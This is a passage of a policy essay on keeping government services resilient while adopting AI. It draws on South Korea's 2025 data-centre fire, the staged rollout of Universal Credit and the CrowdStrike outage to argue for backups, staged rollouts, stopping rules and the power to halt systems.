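The agency compared the temporary totals for 21 diseases with the official records and found a correlation of 0.99. This is a weaker test of the totals' accuracy than it sounds, because chickenpox is common and cholera rare in both sets of figures. If the forms had missed exactly half the cases of every disease, the correlation would have been 1.

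The totals are better evidence. The forms captured 3,913 cases, 4.5% fewer than the 4,098 in the official records. The gap was larger for some diseases, such as hepatitis C, with 350 cases instead of 401. The agency thinks laboratories confirmed some of the missing cases later. It had no measure of how much the outage slowed reports or whether it affected public health.

The agency concluded that simple tools independent of the official system can keep essential reporting going. It also called for backup sites in different regions, routine tests of recovery systems and regular drills. The low number of cases probably helped, since the forms handled only about 120 a day, or one every two days for each of the country's roughly 260 health centres. A fallback for a national benefits system might have to handle thousands of claims a day, and staff would need access to each claimant's records.

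### The warning in 2023

South Korea had suffered a major government outage less than two years earlier. On 17 November 2023, a router problem disrupted 189 government systems, including Government24, the main portal for public services. Monitoring software raised an alert at 1:42 am, but control room staff routinely kept the alert window closed and didn't notice until 8:40, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*. Under the government's rules, staff should have fixed the fault within 105 minutes. Full restoration took 56 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Administrative network fully restored after 56-hour crash* (2023).

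The national auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that NIRS had prioritised replacing individual ministries' equipment over equipment they shared. The amount of outdated shared equipment grew by 47%, compared with just over 8% for individual equipment. Ministries probably have less reason to press for a shared router than for a new server of their own. The auditor published these findings on 29 September 2025, three days after the fire began.

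In response to the 2023 outage, the government promised in the Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Built on Trust and Collaboration* (2024) to prevent failures and restore services faster. In January 2025 it also amended the e-government law to require plans for managing failures and a system for grading computer systems by importance, as the government's draft *전자정부법 시행령 일부개정령안* explains. These measures could improve planning, but they did not themselves provide a second set of servers.

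In 2024 the government barred investment in disaster recovery for its two most important grades of system until pilot projects had found an "optimal model", according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). That March, one agency asked NIRS to set up a backup for a top-grade system. NIRS refused in April because the government had not settled its policy.

Testing first is usually sensible before launching a new system, but here the existing systems stayed exposed while the government looked for the best way to protect them. Even an imperfect standby server installed in 2024 would have been more useful during the fire than a better design in 2026.

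A backup centre in the city of Gongju was also late. The government had meant to finish it by 2012, but builders completed it only in May 2023, and it still lacked working recovery systems. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reports that the 25.1 billion won budgeted for its equipment in 2024 went unspent. The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* (2025) reports that about 19 billion won had been spent and the project was 66.9% complete by May 2025. The budget for 2025 was only 1.6 billion won.

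### What the auditors found

The Board of Audit and Inspection's September 2026 report on the fire listed 18 violations. NIRS had hired two companies to move the batteries for 3.04 billion won. One passed its entire share of the work to the other, which illegally subcontracted its own share to a third company. That company gave the dismantling to two firms that were not registered to do electrical work.

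NIRS had several chances to notice. An employee of one of the two original contractors missed all ten progress meetings. In August 2025 the site manager told NIRS that outside workers would be coming, but NIRS did not check who employed them or whether their firms were registered. It also accepted the contractor's plan to proceed without the battery manufacturer's help.

Before the fire, an official had refused a fire safety inspection, saying the server rooms were a security zone. Herald Business dates the refusal to May 2024, while The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) puts it about five months before the fire. The refusal kept out people who could have recognised the danger. During the fire, NIRS asked firefighters not to spray water because it might damage the network, and they did not begin spraying until three hours after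 the fire started.

NIRS had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. A study for the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, after including lost data, officials' lost productivity and the public's wasted time. These indirect losses made up about 70% of the total. An agency that counts only damage to its own building will spend too little on backups, because other people bear most of the cost of an outage.

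The auditors asked the interior ministry to suspend the team leader responsible and discipline others. The criminal case remained open in October 2026, when prosecutors asked police to investigate further, according to Financial News' *공소청 '국가 전산망 마비' 국정자원 화재 사건 보완수사 요구* (2026).

### Deciding what to restore first

Under the old grading method, some systems that mattered greatly to the public had low priority because few people used them directly. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다* (2026) reports that the interior ministry finished regrading 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives in August 2026. The recovery targets below come from the National AI Strategy Committee's February 2026 plan.

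| Grade | Systems | Target recovery time | Planned protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core national systems | 73 | Within an hour | Two sites running at once |
| A2, essential public services | 157 | 3 to 12 hours | A second system on standby |
| A3, important administration | 671 | 1 to 5 days | Continuously copied data |
| A4, everything else | 14,132 | None given | Backups stored at another site |

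The committee had listed the disease-reporting system as an example of A2, but the ministry put it in A1. If the government meets the target, the next outage of that system will last at most an hour instead of 32 days.

Cost is a good reason to grade systems. The 2026 plan set aside 212 billion won to run 13 systems at two sites and 94 billion won to copy the data of 121 others. That is about 16 billion won for each system run at two sites and 0.8 billion for each system whose data is copied. Running all 709 Daejeon systems at two sites would cost about 11.6 trillion won at the higher rate, or 33 times the estimated damage from the fire.

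By September 2026 NIRS had finished moving the batteries, and the government planned to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026). The government also plans to copy data to Gongju in real time and to close the Daejeon centre in 2030. Agencies with recovery systems must hold realistic drills at least once a year. The committee's model for these drills is the state nuclear power company, which tests its backup by cutting power to its headquarters without warning.

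The committee also wants to move everything except classified data to private cloud companies. Its task force included executives from Kakao, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and KT Cloud, some of which could win that business. Their advice may be right, since these companies have expertise that NIRS lacks. But the 2022 fire happened in a private data centre, and if ministries all choose the same provider, one failure could again disable many of their services at once, as it did in Daejeon.

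### Shared computing centres and AI

Spreading the 709 systems across agencies' own facilities might have caused more fires, though each would have stopped fewer services. In June 2025, 69.5% of the public facilities that housed the two most important grades of system had not separated their batteries from their servers. *국정자원 불난 뒤에도…환경공단 서버 17곳 '가정용 멀티탭' 꽂아 썼다* (김, 2026) reports that about a month after the fire, auditors at the Korea Environment Corporation found 17 server racks running on household power strips.

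An AI service in the Daejeon building would have stopped along with the rest, and a Chinese county that relies on its province's computing centre is similarly exposed. A province can cheaply store a copy of a model's weights in another city, but it also needs enough processors there to run the model. A finance ministry may object to buying expensive chips that would sit idle unless the main centre failed.

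Records of an AI system's decisions also need a copy at a second site. If a fire destroyed the only log of which claims a model had refused and why, officials might have to reconstruct each case by hand.

The fire provides no evidence about how often AI makes wrong decisions or how long those errors go unnoticed, because no AI decision was at fault and the failure was obvious within hours. The backups South Korea is now building would keep an AI model running through a fire, but they would not correct its mistakes if the model were faulty.

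## How to adopt quickly without failing everywhere at once

Backups can't correct a model's mistakes, so a government that wants to adopt AI quickly also needs other safeguards. The harm from a fault depends on how many errors it causes before staff fix it, how many places have it at once and how each error affects the person involved.

| Safeguard | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Checking decisions before they take effect | Error rate |
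| Staged rollout | Chance that faults coincide |
| Different suppliers, methods or operators | Chance that faults coincide |
| Audits, incident reports and grouped appeals | Detection time |
| Power to halt a system | Correction time |
| Fallbacks, delayed penalties and automatic refunds | Harm per error |

### Setting stages and stopping rules

Suppose an agency has checked n decisions without finding an error. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If a fault that the checks missed could run for W weeks before someone noticed and stopped it, and the agency can accept at most H wrong decisions in that time, the next stage should be no larger than:

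Cases a week = Hn / (3W)

If staff have checked 3,000 decisions and found no errors, the limit is 30 wrong decisions, and a fault takes ten weeks to stop, the next stage can handle 3,000 cases a week. If staff check another 3,000 decisions during that stage and again find no errors, the following stage can be twice as large. Being able to halt a system quickly also allows a faster rollout, because an agency that can stop a fault in one week instead of ten can start with 30,000 cases a week.

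Each stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. In the UK, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, at first waited about six weeks for any money. A four-week stage would have ended before anyone could notice a missing payment.

The agency also needs a stopping rule. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1% and checks a random sample of 300 decisions in each stage. It could stop if it finds eight or more errors. A system with a 1% error rate would fail this test about once in a hundred stages, while one with a 4% error rate would fail about nine times in ten. Officials should set the limit before the stage begins, because once they have announced a launch date they will be tempted to excuse errors that should stop the rollout.

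Agencies often start with the simplest cases. That limits early harm, but officials learn little about the people the system is most likely to fail. They would learn more if each stage of the rollout included a few difficult cases, with staff watching each one.

### Universal Credit's second start

Universal Credit merged six benefits, including unemployment support, help with rent and tax credits for low earners. It runs on conventional software and fixed rules rather than AI. In 2010 the government promised to move eight million households to it by October 2017. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) recounts how the Department for Work and Pensions began building the software before it had settled the rules. Reviewers found the system too insecure to put online, and the government stopped and restarted the project in February 2013. A year later, fewer than 5,000 people were receiving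 the benefit, compared with almost a million in the original plan.

The new version went live in November 2014 with 24 claimants in part of Sutton, south London, and more than 100 people watching over them and the software. From May 2016 the department extended it to other jobcentres (local benefit offices), at first in batches of five. Reaching the first quarter of the jobcentres took three years, and reaching the rest took nine months.

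The table draws on Timmins, the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) and *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), and the government's *220,000 vulnerable customers given personalised support to move to Universal Credit*.

| Stage | What the department learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| New claims, 2016–2018 | It paid 113,000 claims late in 2017, about a quarter of the total | Raised the share paid in full and on time from 55% to 80% during the year |
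| New claims, 2016–2018 | Only 38% of claimants could prove their identity online, not 90% as expected | Had staff do more checks by hand |
| New claims, 2016–2018 | Verifying social tenants' rents took too long | Built an online portal for landlords |
| Transfer of existing claimants, 2022–2023 | 21% of households whose cases had closed lost their old benefit without claiming the new one, not 3% as assumed | Sent a second reminder and raised its forecast |
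| Transfer of ill and disabled claimants, 2024–2026 | Some people needed more help than a letter | Phoned them and visited them at home |

The late payments arrived four weeks late on average, a long time for someone with no savings. If all eight million households had moved at once and the department had paid a quarter of them late, two million would have waited for their money.

The department didn't always fix a problem before going faster. In October 2017 it raised the pace from 5–10 jobcentres a month to about 55. The following March its programme board dropped a requirement that 80% of claimants be able to prove their identity remotely. The department also missed the cost-per-claim target it had set for speeding up. That cost later fell from £699 to £301, according to Civil Service World's *Universal Credit claims could cost DWP as much as the benefits*, but the stopping rules had done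 little to slow the rollout.

Outsiders had more success. The department slowed the transfer of existing claimants and added nine months to the timetable after the National Audit Office advised it to test its readiness for more claimants. In 2019 the government set a legal limit of 10,000 on these transfers, and the department needed Parliament's permission to exceed it. A legal limit is much harder for a programme's own managers to drop.

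Close supervision during an early stage can also make a system look better than it is. In *Universal Credit is a model for how to do government right*, O'Malley quotes the auditors' conclusion that the manual checks in the first pilot would not be "feasible or adequate" nationally.

### The people who did not reply

To transfer existing claimants, the department sent them a letter giving three months to apply for Universal Credit. Tax credit payments ended automatically for anyone who missed the deadline, according to a briefing by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity (CPAG, 2024). As in Michigan and Australia, people who did not respond faced a serious consequence.

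The department had tested the process on 1,848 claimants in 2022 and commissioned interviews with 30. Some of them thought that the letter didn't apply to them, or that the department would transfer them without an application. When far more people than expected failed to apply, the department raised its forecast of non-applicants among households with only tax credits to 26% and kept sending letters. In a later briefing, CPAG (2024) warned that new research into why people didn't apply was unlikely to come in time to affect the next transfers.

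*Completing the move to Universal Credit* reports that by the end of March 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions had sent letters to 2.35 million people, of whom 360,030 (15%) had lost their old benefits without claiming the new one. Some of them may have earned too much to qualify or decided that the money wasn't worth the trouble, so the 15% isn't an error rate. But if only a tenth of the 360,030 needed the benefit and misunderstood the letter, about 36,000 people wrongly lost support.

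The department was reassured by how few complaints it received. A minister later said that the transfer of the most recent 500,000 people had produced only 35 complaints. But people who don't realize they could have claimed have no reason to complain. Phoning a random sample of 1,000 people who had lost their benefits would therefore have provided much better evidence.

Later stages gave more help to people who did not respond. In most groups receiving Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, 94% to 99% claimed Universal Credit. The calls and visits probably contributed, but the department's earlier tests had found that people on tax credits were less likely to claim than others. Charities and landlords also met officials every month and reported problems before they became widespread. The Department for Work and Pensions (2025) has published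 its lessons from the transfers in a series of papers that other agencies could use.

### What the delay cost

Universal Credit will have taken nearly nine years longer than planned, only partly because of caution. The rushed first attempt wasted several years, and policy changes required more software. Between 2018 and 2023, the expected cost of introducing the benefit rose by £912 million, to £2.9 billion. Of that increase, £219 million came from running the programme for longer and £415 million from a new programme to find fraud and error.

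The department also ran the old version alongside the new one until 2019. This had cost £837 million by March 2018. Staff learned how claimants reacted to the benefit, but the department did not plan to reuse most of the old software.

Delays also cost claimants money. In 2022 the government postponed moving 600,000 people off Employment and Support Allowance until 2028, to save about £1 billion in benefits rather than to make the transfer safer. The department estimated that 51% of them would be about £130 a month better off on Universal Credit, so that group would have lost roughly £40 million in total for each month of delay. The government later brought the transfer forward. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2026), a minister extended the deadline for the last of these claimants by three months, to 30 June 2026, to give vulnerable people more time.

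The long preparation clearly helped in the first months of the pandemic, when claims peaked at 18 times their normal rate and the website slowed but did not crash. However, the department had to relax some checks, and fraud and error rose.

### CrowdStrike's update to everyone

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers around the world, and those that loaded it crashed. The file contained rules for recognising attacks and was not one of the company's AI models.

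CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a definition in the software that listed 21 pieces of information a rule could examine, when the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the program read memory outside the list and crashed the whole computer.

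The company had tested the software, and several earlier files of the same kind had worked. But none of those tests or files had used the 21st position, so more like them would not have found the fault. A separate automatic validator approved the new file because it was built on the same mistaken assumption, that the software would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of computers first, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes and the rest could have kept working. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the affected type of software was back online. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file, so customers who also had some of those could keep using them.

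The company changed its release process in several ways:

- It tests every new set of rules, instead of relying on a test of the first set of each type.
- It sends new rules to a small group of computers first, then to successively larger groups.
- It waits between groups to collect data, and withdraws the rules if they cause problems.
- Customers can choose when and where they receive updates.

Letting customers choose when to install an update means a hospital can wait until others have tried it. But if every customer waits, nobody tests it. A government could avoid this by rotating which province goes first and giving that province extra engineers.

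A short wait between groups works well for catching crashes but not for catching a wrong eligibility rule, which may look normal for weeks. A benefits agency can usually wait three months between groups, unlike CrowdStrike, whose security updates have to arrive before attackers do.

### Independent checks that are really independent

Agencies can also make failures less likely to coincide by using systems that differ from one another.

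| Option | Main cost | When the independence is only apparent |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | A second contract and staff who understand both products | Both products use the same base model or data centre |
| A different method, such as a fixed formula that recalculates a payment | Someone has to write the formula and update it when the law changes | Both methods read the same wrong record |
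| A human check | Staff time on every case | The employee sees only the evidence that the model selected |
| A common standard with separate operators | Time to agree on the standard, and engineers for each operator | The standard contains the mistake, or every operator runs the same software |

A second supplier helps most with outages and bad updates, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A simple formula is usually a cheaper and more independent check than a second model, but it covers only the parts of a decision that officials can write down as rules.

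Having people check every decision is expensive. If an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and each check takes 15 minutes, it needs about 140 full-time employees. If it checks only the 1,000 decisions that would stop someone's benefit, it needs seven. The smaller team would miss payments that are too high, but most people would rather the government made that mistake than wrongly cut off their income.

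An agency can measure whether its staff check the model by adding files with known mistakes to their work. If staff approve 60 of 100 such files, they are catching less than half of the errors. The agency could then hide the model's answer until employees have made their own decision, which takes longer but makes it harder to just agree with the model.

A common standard lets separately run systems work together, as with the EU's COVID certificates. Standards are less suited to decisions that depend on local judgment, such as how much home care someone needs.

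### Stopping a system and repairing the damage

A local office should not need permission to stop an AI system from deciding the office's cases, and a central body should be able to stop the system everywhere. The local office may notice a fault first, but it can't protect people elsewhere. The central body's leaders should not be responsible for meeting the adoption target. Officials found that the Universal Credit programme worked best when its board had a chair from outside the civil service and ministers' offices, because people could then discuss problems more openly.

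Contracts can make a system slow to shut down. Neil Couling, who led Universal Credit for a decade, said that a department needs "the ability to quickly pull out" and that this is very hard when a contract commits it to a supplier's product (Markson, 2026, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*). The department hired its own engineers for the second version of Universal Credit, but a small agency can't easily do that. It could instead insist on a contract that lets it suspend the system immediately, without first negotiating who is at fault.

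Stopping part of the system is sometimes enough. If a model begins to refuse twice as many claims as usual, the software could automatically suspend refusals while continuing to approve claims and pay people. Staff would then have time to find out whether the model or the economy had changed.

An agency can also delay every adverse decision and use the time to contact the person affected. Suppose a system proposes to stop 1,000 benefits of £100 a week, and 100 of these decisions are wrong. A two-week delay costs £180,000 in payments to the 900 people who no longer qualify. If staff find all 100 mistakes in that time, the agency has spent £1,800, plus staff time, for each person it protected. That seems worth paying to prevent an eviction, but not to prevent a delay to a fishing licence.

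Fallbacks need enough capacity for a surge in demand. When the pandemic began, Universal Credit's helpline received 2.2 million calls in a single day. The department asked people to stop calling and had staff phone them instead, which let it deal with cases in order. People also need access to a fallback before they lose the main system. When Estonia suspended people's identity cards, those who already had a phone-based identity could use that instead. A paper form that nobody has used for five years is unlikely to work as well.

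Appeals can reveal a fault if someone compares them. An agency could record the reason for each successful appeal and, after ten succeed for the same reason, suspend similar decisions until it has checked them all. Under such a rule, the successful appeals against Robodebt could have halted it.

To correct past cases in bulk, the agency needs a record of which model version handled each case, what information the model used and whether a person changed the result. The Cyberspace Administration of China tells departments to record the source, type and amount of data that their models use. Those records could help departments trace a fault to bad data, but they would also need case records to find everyone affected. Once an agency knows who was wrongly refused, it should pay them without requiring a new application, since people who misunderstood the first letter may also miss one asking them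 to reapply.

### Who has to report failures

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties don't apply to a welfare office that uses one of the models. If the office gives a sound model the wrong income limit and refuses benefits to 5,000 families as a result, the developer may never find out, and the mistake would probably not count as a reportable incident under either law.

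Some government users have their own duties, for example under the US rules on high-impact AI and China's guidelines. But none of these rules guarantees that another agency using the same system will hear about a fault in time.

A useful incident report would give the model version, the number of people affected, and the dates when the harm began, when someone recognised it and when it stopped. Other agencies could then check their own cases. Officials would report more readily if they faced no penalty for reporting a fault promptly but a serious one for hiding it.

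Public registers of algorithms can help agencies find others that use the same system, but only if the system is listed. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, reports that a UK campaign group used freedom of information requests to discover that a government department's system had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud or error. An earlier inquiry by the data protection regulator had found no evidence of undue harm from the department's algorithms. Qian adds that governments still rarely disclose how such systems are designed and operated.

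Researchers can estimate how complete a register is by comparing it with a second list, such as government contracts. If 60 systems appear in the register, 50 appear in the contracts, and 20 appear in both, there are probably about 60 × 50 / 20 = 150 systems in total, of which the register includes 40%. The true share is probably lower, because a free tool that an office adopts quietly may appear on neither list.

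Even a complete register can't show how systems affect each other. Segeren and colleagues describe how Dutch welfare agencies exchange data automatically through a shared network called SUWInet, so a person may suffer harm that no single agency caused. An auditor therefore needs access to several agencies' records for the same person. Someone also has to act on what the audit finds. The National Audit Office's advice slowed Universal Credit because Parliament was paying attention, but Robodebt resumed after the Ombudsman's report.

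Qian proposes a legal duty for public bodies to take reasonable care when they design and operate welfare algorithms. The threat of having to pay compensation could persuade an agency to test more carefully, but a lawsuit may take years to stop a fault. The Robodebt claimants argued for such a duty, but their case settled without a ruling on the question.

### Matching the pace to the harm

Safeguards can delay useful services, and some produce only paperwork. An agency could run a pilot, publish a register entry and appoint an oversight board without changing any decision. For each safeguard, the agency can ask which result would lead it to stop or redesign the system. If no result would, it can drop that safeguard.

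For the safeguards that remain, the pace should depend on how easily the agency can undo a mistake. For example, an agency might have two AI systems that each handle 20,000 cases a week and save staff 20 minutes a case. If it delayed either one by ten weeks for more tests, it would lose about 67,000 hours of staff time. Both have passed checks on 3,000 decisions without an error, and a fault in either would take five weeks to find and stop.

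The first system fills in application forms, which applicants can read and correct before they submit them. Most mistakes take an hour to fix, so the agency decides that it can accept 2,000 of them. Under the formula, the next stage can handle up to 400,000 cases a week, twenty times the national total. The agency can therefore launch the system everywhere almost immediately, perhaps after a few days in one region to catch crashes. It should still let applicants amend a form later, and backdate their payments when they do, because they may not notice that the system left out a disability.

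The second system stops benefits. If one wrongful stop in 20 leaves a family homeless, even ten wrongful stops have a 40% chance of doing so to at least one family. With a limit of ten wrongful stops, the formula allows 2,000 cases a week, a tenth of the total. If the agency can find and halt a fault within one week, the formula allows 10,000. If the system only prepares the file and an employee contacts the person before stopping benefits, the agency can use it nationwide much sooner, though it will save less staff time.

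In an emergency, it can make sense to act first and check later. In spring 2020, the UK relaxed its checks so that people who had suddenly lost their income could get Universal Credit quickly. Families needed money for food immediately, and the government could later recover some of what it paid by mistake. It still had to do so slowly, because taking too much from later payments would have caused the same hardship a few months later.
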